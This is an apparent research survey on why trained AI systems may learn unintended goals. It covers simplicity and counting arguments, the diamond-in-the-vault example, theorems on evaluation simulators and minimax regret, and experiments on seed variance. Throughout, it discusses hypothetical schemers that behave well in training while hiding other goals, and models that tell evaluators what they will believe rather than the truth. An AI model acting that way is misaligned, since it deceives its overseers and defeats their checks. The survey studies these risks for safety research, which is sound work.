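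Readers replied that one should count weight settings instead of functions. A simple function corresponds to more settings than a complex one, as Valle Pérez and colleagues found for small networks, so counting this way is compatible with generalization and brings the counting argument close to the simplicity argument. One reader pointed out that "The goal is" is a shorter specification than "The goal is helpfulness". If the weights leave the goal unspecified, whatever random content takes its place becomes the goal, and most such content will not be helpfulness.

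This reply shows that the addition example does not refute every counting argument. But a pessimist who counts weights has to show that schemers take up more of weight space than models with the intended goal, not just that a schemer might want many different things. Nobody has measured which takes up more for a capable system.

Another reader asked why moving the coin in a few per cent of levels fixed most of the problem in CoinRun if wrong goals take up so much of weight space. The reply was that those agents could not scheme. An agent that wanted to reach the wall could not have known it was in training and pretended to want the coin, so the new levels changed its goal. The success in CoinRun is therefore good evidence about simple proxies but little evidence about models that understand their training.

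Belrose and Pope also doubt that a capable network would keep its goal in a separate part. Such a design is flexible but inefficient, and networks trained for a whole task usually do better when they specialise. They regard a goal as a way of describing behaviour. Even a system with an explicit internal objective might not pursue it coherently. They imagine a hospital planner that generates many plans for an operation and chooses the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With more plans to choose from, it would probably find one that exploits the classifier's mistakes, such as cleaning the room constantly and never operating. They don't expect it to blackmail the hospital into cancelling all surgery.

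Hubinger does not expect real models to have three neat parts either, but uses this picture to make the analysis tractable. If real networks are more tangled than this, his comparison of description lengths is much weaker, because scheming might require extra machinery throughout the network. The choice between goals still matters on the behavioural view used here, because two models that act alike in training and differently after deployment have different goals, however their weights are organised.

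Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. Their addition example does not support such a low figure, so the estimate has to rest on further claims about inductive bias. One is that networks prefer functions whose output changes little when the input changes, while a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues. But capable language models already do this when one word, such as "not", reverses the meaning of a request. A general preference for smooth functions is therefore weak evidence about whether such a model could learn to scheme.

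### The argument from existing concepts

The optimistic argument starts from what a model learns before anyone trains it to pursue a goal. John Wentworth gives a version in *Alignment By Default* (2020):

1. A model trained to predict the world learns natural abstractions, which are concepts that summarise the information relevant to distant things.
2. What people value is among these concepts, or is easy to express in terms of them.
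3. Later training on human feedback can succeed by using the existing concept, without building a new one.
4. If the feedback does not favour some other target, training will therefore tend to find the concept of what people value.

"Tree" is his example of a natural abstraction. The exact position of each molecule in a tree has almost no predictable effect on anything far away, while the fact that it is a tree is highly informative about other trees. A model with limited capacity does better to store the useful summary. This could explain why image networks with different architectures and training data often represent trees in a simple way, for example through a single neuron.

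A perfect simulation of every molecule in a forest would include the trees but not label them, so someone would still have to specify which collections of molecules count as trees. The optimistic argument therefore requires the model both to predict accurately and to represent the relevant concept in a form that training can find and use.

Wentworth gives about a 70 per cent chance that models trained for prediction will represent human values simply. If they do, he gives only a 10 to 20 per cent chance that further training will align a system. Multiplying these gives 7 to 14 per cent, in line with his overall estimate of about 10 per cent. His main worry is that the training feedback only approximates what people value. It has to be accurate enough to single out human values, but too noisy for the model to do better by predicting how the feedback was produced. He says it may be impossible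 to meet both conditions.

One reviewer objected that "human values" as people use the phrase is contradictory, and that an AI which maximised it might mostly produce displays of virtue. Wentworth answered that he was confident only that the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people, are natural abstractions. He was much less sure about values themselves, because they vary more between cultures than the concept of a tree does. His doubt weakens the second premise, though designers could aim at a narrower concept, such as following a particular person's instructions.

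Another reviewer argued that a model that already has most of the concepts it needs should need fewer labelled examples to learn what people value, but will still need some. The experiments by Warstadt and colleagues fit this claim, since models with more pretraining needed fewer disambiguating examples but still needed some.

The persona selection model is a related, more recent argument, in which fine-tuning only has to select a character that the model already has. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* expresses less confidence that this explanation is complete. Fine-tuning might also give a model goals that don't belong to any character, and longer fine-tuning might make the account less accurate.

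### How much a pointer costs

Hubinger's simplicity argument counts the full complexity of the intended goal against an aligned model. But a schemer also has to understand that goal to behave well in training. Since both models need the concept, the relevant complexity is that of a pointer, meaning whatever connects a concept the model already has to its choices.

Carlsmith estimates how many extra parameters a model could need to point to one concept rather than a simpler one. Suppose a model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, or about a thousand trillion. Each concept can be given a unique 50-bit label, so an efficient labeling system needs at most 50 bits per concept on average. If each bit takes one parameter, then pointing to an average concept takes at most 50 more parameters than pointing to the simplest one. That is one twenty-billionth of the parameters in a trillion-parameter model.

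He concludes that differences in simplicity may be very small. This follows if simplicity matters only because it frees parameters for other uses that increase reward, since 50 parameters would hardly affect the reward. But if training follows a description-length prior, a 50-bit difference favours the simpler goal by about 10¹⁵ to 1. The importance of simplicity therefore depends on how strongly training favours short descriptions.

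The evidence from random networks does not settle this. The bound that Valle Pérez and colleagues used has a constant that sets how much each bit of complexity matters, and the constant's value depends on the network. The bound also concerns the complexity of a whole function, and nobody has shown that it applies to the length of a pointer inside a large model.

### What is true and what the evaluator will believe

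A simple pointer to a concept is useful only if it picks out the right concept. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hard case. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault that people can see only through a camera. The designers train the system to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" on cases where they are confident of the answer. The system could learn to report what it knows about the vault, or it could learn to predict what a person watching the camera would believe. Both strategies give the right answer whenever the person is right. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the first strategy gives "no" and the second gives "yes".

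A capable model probably has both concepts, because predicting human text requires it to represent what people believe as well as what is true. The optimistic premise that the model already has the intended concept can therefore be correct without determining which concept training will use. If pointing to "what is true" takes 23 bits and pointing to "what the evaluator will believe" takes 20, a simplicity prior favours the evaluator's belief by 8 to 1, and swapping the lengths reverses the odds.

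Training examples that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy can overcome such a difference. The table assumes that a learner follows Bayes' rule and that each of these examples favours the intended goal by one nat, as in the earlier example from singular learning theory.

| Extra bits the intended goal takes | Starting odds against it | Examples needed for at least even odds |
|---|---|---|
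| 1 | 2 to 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1 | 7 |
| 50 | about 10¹⁵ to 1 | 35 |
| 10,000 | about 2 × 10³⁰¹⁰ to 1 | 6,932 |

Even a 50-bit disadvantage takes only 35 good examples to overcome. In the vault case, a good example is one where the camera would fool the evaluator but the label is still correct. The designers can stage some of these, for instance by letting one person check the vault while another sees only the camera feed. They cannot stage one for a deception that no person can detect. No training example helps against a schemer, because it gives the intended answer every time.

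Wrong labels have the opposite effect. Suppose one label in a hundred is wrong because the evaluator was fooled. A model that predicts the evaluator's beliefs can fit every label, while a truthful model has to treat the wrong ones as random errors. This adds about 0.056 nats per example to the truthful model's loss, or 56 nats (about 81 bits) over 1,000 examples. A small rate of predictable errors can therefore matter more than any plausible difference in pointer length. Strictly speaking, this is a fault in the reward rather than goal misgeneralization, but it favours the same proxy.

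It also narrows Wentworth's window for capable systems. He hoped that feedback would be too noisy for a model to learn how it was produced. But the more a model understands about people, the better it can predict which mistakes they will make.

With perfect labels, either the pointer to the truth or the pointer to a person's answer could be shorter. Christiano, Cotra and Xu worried that an advanced system might represent the vault in concepts very unlike ours. Translating those concepts into an answer a person would understand could then take a long description, while predicting a person's answer would use the system's existing knowledge of people. The translation would be shorter if there are natural abstractions, because the system's concept of a diamond would then resemble ours. A bias towards faster computation may also favour the truth, since the system would not have to work out what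 someone else believes about the vault.

### The path that training takes

The comparisons so far are between finished models. But gradient descent has to reach a model through small changes, and Hubinger's *How likely is deceptive alignment?* gives a separate argument for the case where that path affects which model results. In this argument, a model first learns rough proxies, then learns more about the world and its own training. Eventually its understanding of what the designers want becomes more accurate than its proxies. Training could then replace the proxies with a pointer to the intended goal, or it could turn them into long-term goals, which would give the model a reason to behave well.

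Hubinger expects the second change, which produces a schemer, to be easier. A pointer can be slightly wrong, as when a duckling follows the first thing it sees instead of its mother, and training may need to correct the pointer many times before it works in every case. But a schemer can use everything it knows about its training straight away, whatever its long-term goal.

Carlsmith objects that gradient descent makes a change only if small steps in that direction raise the reward. Wanting coins for slightly longer than one episode might not make a model any better at getting reward, in which case training would not push it towards wanting coins forever. The intended goal may also be closer to the model's current goal. A model that has learned to seek round gold objects might need only a small correction to seek gold coins, since training has been pushing it that way from the start. He still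 finds the argument worrying, because so many goals could lead to scheming that one of them may be close to the model's current goal.

The path training takes also matters for the simplicity argument. If training always found the simplest long-term goal, that goal might have nothing to do with the training tasks. Carlsmith's example is a model trained to collect coins that ends up with the goal of maximising hydrogen. The proxies in real experiments have all had a clear connection to training, such as the corner where the cheese used to be or the keys that opened the chests. Those agents were too simple to scheme, but their behaviour doesn't support the idea that simplicity alone determines the goal.

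Wheaton argues in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* that deceptive alignment requires four basic properties, beginning with goal-directed behaviour. Hubinger thinks deceptive alignment is the default outcome. Their estimates for systems nobody had built differ widely, mostly because they make different assumptions about inductive bias.

### Selection by behaviour

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) connect these possibilities in Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. They argue that we should expect AI systems to have motivations that lead to behaviour that causes training to select those motivations. A model might want reward for its own sake, have an almost arbitrary long-term goal, or follow a mixture of habits suited to different situations. All three can produce behaviour that training rewards highly.

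When several motivations earn the same reward, selection by behaviour does not favour any of them, so the outcome depends on how likely each one was to begin with, as in the equations from Barzdukas and colleagues. In such cases, the arguments about number and simplicity therefore still matter under the behavioural selection model.

If the evaluator in the vault example can be fooled into rewarding wrong answers, a model that aims for the evaluator's approval gets more reward than one that aims for the truth. Training would then select for the model that aims for approval, even without a preference for simple goals. More capable evaluators would reduce this advantage.

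Comparing only schemers with aligned models leaves out another candidate, the reward-seeker. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as a simple goal that needs no unnecessary instrumental reasoning. It could be simpler than a complicated intended goal and quicker to act on than a scheme. Hubinger is sceptical, because "reward" could mean a number in a computer, the output of a formula or a person's judgement, and it may be hard to specify in terms of what a model usually deals with.

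A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, acknowledges an important omission, which is that a model may change its motivations by reflecting on them. A commenter on the original post also pointed out that if a system keeps learning after deployment, selection continues, so there is no single moment at which to predict its motivations.

### Measurements for the disputed premises

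Each of these disagreements corresponds to something that researchers could measure, at least in small models.

| Disputed premise | Measurement that would decide it |
|---|---|
| Schemers take up more of weight space than models with the intended goal | Train both kinds on purpose, then estimate the volume of weight settings around each that fit the same data |
| A capable network keeps its goal separate from its skills | Replace the internal representation of its target and check whether all its skills now serve the new target |
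| Pretraining gives a model a compact concept of what people want | Count the labelled examples that a simple classifier on its activations needs to match careful human judgement in unfamiliar cases |
| "What is true" is as cheap to point to as "what the evaluator will believe" | Train many copies on cases where the two agree, then test them where the evaluator is wrong and the truth is known |
| Each extra bit halves the chance of learning a goal | Build pairs of goals whose pointers differ by a known number of bits, and record how often training finds each |
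| Training can reach a scheming goal in small steps | Lengthen a model's time horizon gradually and check whether reward rises at each stage |

The evaluator test is the most practical of these, because designers can create cases in which they know more than the evaluator does. Measuring weight space is the hardest, because existing methods for estimating volume work on small networks or near a single solution, and a model that researchers trained to scheme may be in a different region from one that began scheming on its own.

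## What has been proved about learned goals

Nobody has proved how simple an intended goal or a scheming goal would be for a capable system. But learning theory has many theorems about how trained models generalize, and a few recent ones concern goals directly. Most of them show what training or observation cannot establish. The main positive result depends on conditions that current methods only partly meet.

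### Generalization bounds

A generalization bound limits how badly a model can do on new examples, given how it did on its training examples. Suppose designers draw *n* training levels independently from some distribution and score the loss on each level from 0 to 1. Before training, they assign every possible policy *h* a prior probability P(*h*). Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy with no training loss satisfies

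average loss on new levels ≤ (ln(1/P(*h*)) + ln(1/δ)) / *n*

With 100,000 levels, δ = 0.01 and a prior of 2⁻⁵⁰, the right-hand side is about 0.0004. A policy that made no mistakes in training would therefore lose at most 0.04 per cent of the attainable reward on new levels.

PAC-Bayes bounds apply the same idea to a learner that picks its policy at random from a distribution. They replace ln(1/P(*h*)) with a measure of how far training moves that distribution from the prior. This penalty stays small when many weight settings fit the data, so these bounds suit neural networks better. A prior that matches the network's simplicity bias also makes them tighter.

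But the "new levels" in both kinds of bound come from the same distribution as the training levels. In CoinRun with every coin at the end of the level, a policy that seeks the coin and one that runs to the wall both have zero training loss and do equally well on new levels of that kind. The bound is correct for both. If the wall-seeking policy is simpler, with a prior of 2⁻⁴⁰, its bound is slightly lower, at 0.03 per cent. Training on more levels of the same kind lowers the bounds for both policies towards zero.

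A bound can be extended to new conditions if the training data already include examples of them. If no kind of level is more than *w* times as common after the shift as before it, the average loss can grow by at most a factor of *w*. Suppose disambiguating levels make up 0.1 per cent of training and all of deployment, so that *w* is 1,000. The bound of 0.04 per cent then becomes about 39 per cent, which is weak but informative. However, this bound applies only to a policy with no training loss. A policy with an average loss of 0.001 could fail on every disambiguating level. If training contains no such levels, *w* is infinite and there is no bound.

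### When training is ambiguous between two goals

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a result about this last case. They treat an agent as a rule that produces a policy for each set of conditions it might face, and call it robustly capable if each of those policies is optimal. Their result uses three definitions:

- Training is ambiguous between two goals if exactly the same policies are optimal for both under every training condition.
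- A second goal substantially diverges from the first if, under some other condition, every policy that is best for the second does very badly on the first.
- A training method is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may produce either.

Suppose training is consistent with both the intended goal and a substantially different one, and the training method does not favor any of the agents that are robustly capable in training over the others. The method may then produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal under new conditions.

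The proof uses an agent that pursues the second goal perfectly under all conditions. Because training is ambiguous between the two goals, this agent is also optimal for the intended goal throughout training, so the method may produce it. But because the goals diverge, the agent does very badly on the intended goal under some conditions outside training.

This establishes that a misgeneralizing agent exists among the candidates, but it gives no probability that training will produce one. For the rest of its argument, the theorem relies on the indifference condition, which an inductive bias can break. For example, the theorem would not apply if developers could prove that their architecture and optimiser always lead to the coin-seeking policy. A proof that they always lead to the wall-seeking policy would also break the condition, but the outcome would be worse. The theorem does not establish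 whether any real inductive bias always leads to either policy.

The definition depends on what developers know, so the theorem can still apply to a network that has a bias. CoinRun agents strongly tended to run to the end of the level, but nobody could have derived this from the network's design before the experiment. LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem about XOR is the kind of result that would help, because it proves which of two features a particular network learns when trained on particular data. But their network learned the shortcut, and nobody has a comparable proof for a large model's goals.

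The paper's abstract claims that no training strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent. The proof supports this claim only with the indifference condition, which Friedl and colleagues include in the body of the paper but not in the abstract. The omission matters because a method that gives feedback only on behaviour can still favour some policies over others that earn the same reward. For example, the small transformers that learned to form questions received no information about which rule to use, yet their training objective affected which one they learned.

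### Agents that simulate the evaluator

Friedl and colleagues apply this result to systems that answer questions, as in the example of the diamond in the vault. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if the agent considers it the most probable. An honest agent can be wrong, like a football referee who trusts a mistaken linesman. But if an agent's inputs determine the right answer and the agent is capable enough, its best guess will always be correct. Truthful and honest policies are then the same, so developers who reward true answers also reward honesty.

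In practice, an evaluator decides which answers to reward. Suppose an agent judges whether programs are correct, and a human engineer checks its judgements. An evaluation simulator is an agent that gives whatever verdict it expects the engineer to reach.

By Theorem 5.1, if the engineer makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. A mistake is learnable if the agent's best prediction of the engineer's verdict differs from its best estimate of the truth. For example, suppose the engineer misses a certain bug 70 per cent of the time. An agent that recognises the bug is rewarded 70 per cent of the time if it answers "correct" and 30 per cent if it answers "incorrect". If the engineer missed the bug only 30 per cent of the time, and unpredictably, the honest answer would be rewarded more often.

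Inductive bias cannot solve this problem unless it makes the agent give up reward, because the fault is in the feedback.

In Theorem 5.2, the engineer makes no mistakes in training but would make some under other conditions. This could happen if all the training programs are easy to check and some later programs contain failures too subtle for the engineer to detect. As in the vault example, an honest agent and an evaluation simulator earn the same reward throughout training. If the method is indifferent between robustly capable agents, it may produce the evaluation simulator. A better evaluator helps by making fewer mistakes in the conditions the agent will meet later, but the theorem still applies unless the evaluator makes no mistakes there.

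Both theorems assume that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, so they leave out the case that worried Christiano, Cotra and Xu, in which a system represents the vault in concepts unlike ours. Theorem 5.1 also relies on an earlier result by Richens and Everitt, which covers almost all environments in which the agent makes a single decision, the best policy has to change with the conditions, and the decision cannot affect the reward by changing something else in the environment. An agent that could persuade the engineer to give a different verdict would violate the last of these assumptions.

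### Minimax regret

Ambiguity in this sense ends as soon as one training condition has different optimal policies for the two goals. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues showed that, with training on average reward, a proxy can persist if levels that distinguish the goals are rare enough.

Suppose 0.1 per cent of training levels distinguish the intended goal from the proxy, failing one of these levels gives a loss of 1, and training can end at any policy whose average loss is within 0.01 of the best possible. A policy that always pursues the proxy has an average loss of 0.001, which is well within that margin, so training can end with that policy.

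The same researchers instead propose minimax regret training, which looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, meaning the regret it would suffer if an adversary chose the levels. For the policy above, the adversary would choose only disambiguating levels, so the worst-case regret is 1 although the average loss is 0.001.

They prove that any policy within ε of the minimax optimum has an average regret of at most ε on every distribution of levels. Their main version assumes that the agent can observe everything about its level. Some policy is then optimal in every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of this optimum has a worst-case regret of at most ε, and no distribution of levels can give it more regret than the one the adversary chooses. In the example, a tolerance of 0.01 now excludes the proxy, whose worst-case regret is 100 times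 larger.

The theorem requires no particular inductive bias, because every near-optimal policy will do well on the intended goal, regardless of which one training selects. Inductive bias can still affect whether training reaches a near-optimal policy.

Maximising worst-case reward would not work as well. If some levels are impossible, every policy has a worst-case reward of zero, so they all score the same. Minimising worst-case regret avoids this problem because even the best policy gets zero reward in an impossible level, so every policy has zero regret there.

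The guarantee covers only levels that the adversary could have chosen. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that designers can train on any disambiguating levels they identify, and that the reward in those levels correctly reflects the intended goal. Both conditions may be hard to meet in unusual situations. The theorem also does not cover a model that behaves well until it detects that it is no longer in training, unless the adversary can reproduce the cues the model would use to detect this.

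### How current methods perform

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea with a mouse in three small maze games. The cheese was usually in a corner in the first game and usually on a dish in the second. The third was a version of Langosco's game with keys and chests. They varied the share of disambiguating levels from 0.001 to 10 per cent and also tried none.

Standard training, which draws levels from a fixed mixture, produced agents that pursued the proxy in the corner and key games until disambiguating levels made up about 10 per cent of the mixture. About 1 per cent was enough in the dish game, and 2 per cent removed most of the problem in CoinRun. Training for much longer helped only slightly in the dish game. The theorem's condition on the share of disambiguating levels is the same in every game, so these differences must have other causes, possibly including the agents' biases.

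The researchers then tried two methods that approximate minimax regret. Both keep a store of levels where the agent's estimated regret is high and train on those levels repeatedly. The simpler method can store only levels drawn from the original mixture. The other also makes random edits to stored levels.

Estimating regret requires a value for the best achievable reward in each level. For a practical estimate, the researchers used the highest reward the agent had ever earned in that level. As an idealised alternative, they calculated the true maximum with a graph algorithm, which is possible only because the games are simple.

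In the corner game, every version of both methods avoided the proxy when 1 per cent of levels were disambiguating. With the true maximum, the editing method avoided it in all three games at every nonzero share of disambiguating levels tested, even one in 100,000.

However, the editing method did worse than standard training in the key game when it used the practical estimate. Disambiguating levels in that game have few chests, so the agent rarely earns a high reward there by chance. The estimate of the best achievable reward is then too low, so the agent's regret appears low on levels where it is high.

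When the original mixture contained no disambiguating levels, the main versions of both methods could not find any. In further tests, the editing method could still prevent misgeneralization if its edits could turn ordinary levels into disambiguating ones. Designers would need to include such edits in the set they choose, which may be hard if they have not thought of the proxy.

### Why simplicity cannot identify preferences

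Minimax regret requires a reward that is correct even in rare situations. Designers could try to infer one from people's behaviour by assuming that the simplest explanation of that behaviour is right. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that this assumption is not enough.

A person can be modelled by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns the reward into a policy π = *p*(*R*). The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes. For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy. So even an observer who knew what the person would do in every situation could not work out what the person wants.

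In the paper's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She may want to win money and think, based on the cards, that his hand is probably weak. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that his hand is strong. The two rewards are exact opposites, but both explain the call. An observer who could see how Alice reached her decision might tell which is right.

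More observations of a real person would help with this example, but only because observers make further assumptions about how people plan. Without such assumptions, at least three strange explanations always fit:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces π whatever the reward.
- The person wants to do exactly what π does at each moment, and the planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
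- The person wants to avoid doing what π does, and the planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

A preference for short descriptions does not rule these out, because a program for any of them needs little more than a description of π. No explanation can be much shorter than a description of π, since combining its planner and reward gives π. All three are therefore close to the shortest possible.

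Similarly, we can reverse the sign of the reward in the true explanation and make the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it receives. The behaviour stays the same, and the explanation gets at most a few bits longer. Preferring simpler explanations therefore cannot reliably distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without a full proof, that the true explanation is considerably more complex than the strange ones. It has to specify how strongly each bias affects the person, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what they will pay for chocolate or wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational, and may change their minds when the question is worded differently. If this is right, a description-length prior would favour the strange explanations over the true one.

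The proof assumes a reasonable programming language in which simple operations, such as reversing a sign, have short programs. Someone could design a language in which the true explanation is a single character, but only if they already knew that explanation. Adding a penalty for computing time does not help, because the explanation in which the person wants nothing takes about as long to run as π itself.

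The theorem concerns description length, not the inductive biases of neural networks. People often agree about what others want, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. The theorem allows that a language model might learn some of these assumptions from pretraining text, but it implies that a bias towards simple explanations could not be enough on its own to infer what people want.

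### Predicting an agent from its behaviour

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by assuming that a trained model pursues its goal competently. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how much an observer could then predict about the agent's choices after a shift. They assume that the agent has an internal causal model of the world, chooses whatever that model predicts is best, and is right about the effects of each decision in its training environment. The observer sees what the agent sees and does, but not its causal model.

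Their example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In training, 40 per cent of patients have a certain blood pressure reading. A works for all of these patients and B for half, so patients who have the reading and recover make up 40 per cent of everyone given A and 20 per cent of everyone given B.

Now suppose a second drug gives every patient this reading. Nobody has observed how well A or B works for the other 60 per cent of patients once the drug has changed their reading. With the second drug, A could therefore work for 40 to 100 per cent of all patients, and B for 20 to 80 per cent. The system might estimate that A works for 80 per cent and B for 20, or that A works for 40 per cent and B for 80. Both estimates fit everything it has learned and done in training but lead to opposite choices.

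The observer can rule out a treatment only if the other one is certain to look better to the system. Suppose 90 per cent of training patients had the reading, and the share of all patients who both had it and recovered was 80 per cent with A and 50 per cent with B. After the shift, A would then work for at least 80 per cent of patients and B for at most 60 per cent, so the observer could be sure that the system would choose A.

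Bellot and colleagues prove an exact condition of this kind for shifts that fix some variables at known values. Observing the agent in several environments narrows down the beliefs it could have. But if the agent learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, not how, the observer cannot rule out any decision, however much training data there is.

These results assume that the observer knows what the agent values. A system that has learned a proxy might instead value its own measure of health. If the observer knows nothing about how that measure relates to real recovery, the training data again don't rule out any decision.

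Partial knowledge of the system's measure helps a little. Suppose we know that it counts as healthy at least 90 per cent of the patients who recover. In the original example, A's success rate minus B's could be as low as −0.4 after the shift. When the system uses its own measure, the guaranteed minimum falls to −0.64, where −1 would mean no information. Friedl and colleagues say this analysis applies only to proxies that remain correlated with the real goal after the shift, but the calculation uses only the correlation in training.

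### What each theorem assumes

The table sorts these results by their assumptions. None derives from a network's architecture and optimiser which goal training will favour, so designers cannot use them to predict which of two goals a particular network will learn when both earn the same reward.

| Result | Data | Bias | Optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization bounds | New cases come from the training distribution | A prior chosen before training, which affects how tight the bound is | Any method, given the training loss it achieves |
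| Ambiguous training may produce the wrong goal, including an evaluation simulator | Both goals have the same optimal policies in training | Developers cannot rule out any agent that is capable in training | Optimal in training |
| Learnable mistakes always produce an evaluation simulator | The evaluator makes predictable mistakes in training | No assumption | Optimal for the evaluator's feedback |
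| Average-reward training permits a proxy | The share of disambiguating levels is no larger than the tolerance | No assumption, because the result concerns only what is possible | Within the tolerance of the best average reward |
| Minimax regret excludes a proxy | The adversary can choose any level met later, and the reward is correct there | No assumption | Within the tolerance of the smallest worst-case regret |
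| Simplicity cannot identify preferences | The observer knows the person's whole policy | A preference for short descriptions in a reasonable language | No assumption about how well the person plans |
| Limits on predicting an agent | The observer knows the effects of every decision in training | The agent acts on a causal model that is correct in training | The agent chooses what its model predicts is best |

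## What evidence would show that a bias favours the intended goal

A claim that a bias favours the intended goal needs experimental evidence unless it has been proved. Developers who rely on the claim also need to know whether it holds for the particular large model they are about to train.

### What a demonstration needs

Before they see any results, researchers should state the intended goal and the tasks their claim covers. Otherwise they could say that whichever goal the network learned was the intended one. The choice of tasks matters because a test on animals alone, for example, cannot distinguish a bias towards the intended goal from a bias towards shape.

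The training data must then be consistent with both goals. Researchers can check this by writing a policy for each goal and scoring both policies on the training data. In CoinRun with every coin at the end of the level, the two scores would be nearly equal. In Waterbirds and the celebrity photographs, some training examples contradict the shortcut. Experiments on these datasets show how well a network uses weak evidence against the shortcut, and the results may not carry over to data without such evidence.

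The comparison should change only the bias. Li and colleagues came close when they moved the label from the end of a comment to the start and kept the data, architecture and model size the same. Researchers should also avoid tuning either version on data from after the shift, because that data gives information about the intended goal.

Each version of the training method needs many random seeds, because a single run may owe its result to chance.

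Researchers should also choose the shift in advance. If they try 20 independent shifts on which a bias has no effect, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will look significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The choice of test object alone made maze agents appear to prefer colour in one experiment and shape in another.

Finally, the effect has to persist at larger scale. Researchers could measure it at several model sizes, predict the result for the next size up, and then train a model of that size to test the prediction.

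Existing studies tend to meet some of these requirements at the expense of others.

| Kind of study | Usually meets | Usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Small agents in mazes and games | Ambiguous training data, sometimes hundreds of seeds | Larger scale, and in colour and shape tests an intended goal |
| Image classifiers with shortcuts | Stated goal, standard shift | Fully ambiguous data |
| Small language models learning grammar | Stated goal, ambiguous data, one change at a time, fixed shift | Many seeds, larger scale |
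| Networks with randomly drawn weights | Up to a million runs or more | Intended goal, any shift |
| Changes to the training text of larger language models | Stated goal, more realistic scale | A change of bias alone, many independent runs |

The experiments on forming questions by Ahuja and colleagues come closest, though they used only five seeds and small transformers.

### Models that differ only by seed

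Two studies from 2019 and 2020 showed that a model's behaviour can depend heavily on the random seed even when every run scores equally well on an ordinary test.

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the final classifier. On new examples like those in training, every model scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent, and pairs of models gave the same answer 93.1 per cent of the time on average.

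The researchers then tested for a shortcut, the assumption that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", but a model using the shortcut would answer that it does. Accuracy on sentences like these ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent across runs, where guessing would give 50. McCoy and colleagues think the training loss has many local minima that a learner with weak biases is equally likely to reach, so making runs more consistent may require stronger biases.

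Later work on the same 100 models supports the idea that they learned different kinds of solution. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes Juneja and colleagues' finding that the models that generalized and those that used the shortcut lie in different basins (regions of low loss separated by higher loss).

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They contrast this with cases where the training data favour a shortcut. Models trained in the same way should then share the same defects, whereas underspecified training can produce models with different defects.

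One example is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns: the transmission rate β and the average number of days *D* that a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/*D*, so early data determine only this difference. The rate is 0.1 a day both when β = 0.2 and *D* = 10 and when β = 0.6 and *D* = 2. But the forecast share of the population infected at the peak is about 15 per cent with the first pair of values and about 1.5 per cent with the second. The forecast therefore depends on the values from which the fitting procedure starts.

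The same thing happened when D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a neural network, on ImageNet with 50 different seeds. Accuracy on ordinary test photographs averaged 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions it averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Accuracy on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict which networks would do better on the altered ones, so choosing the run with the highest ordinary accuracy would not have helped.

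They also pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 models did about equally well on the task, but they differed greatly in how far they relied on gender stereotypes about occupations. The correlation between a model's gender associations and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

Variation between seeds is therefore evidence of how strong a bias is. When models trained from different seeds use different features, the bias is too weak to determine which feature a model will use. When they all use the proxy, as the CoinRun agents did, either the bias towards it is strong or the data favour it. An average that hides this variation is a poor basis for a claim about what training will produce.

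Some of the variation between training runs comes from the choice of test examples. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 points on the whole distribution the test examples were drawn from. Most of the differences between its runs therefore depended on which examples were in the test set. For the larger model the figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so most of its variation was real. This is also evidence against assuming that larger models will be more consistent.

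### How many runs are enough

Suppose each independent training run has a probability *p* of producing a model with the proxy goal. The chance that none of *n* runs produces one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If none does, we can rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, any *p* for which this chance is below 0.05. For 60 runs, the upper limit on *p* is 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or 4.9 per cent.

| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate still allowed at 95% confidence |
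|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

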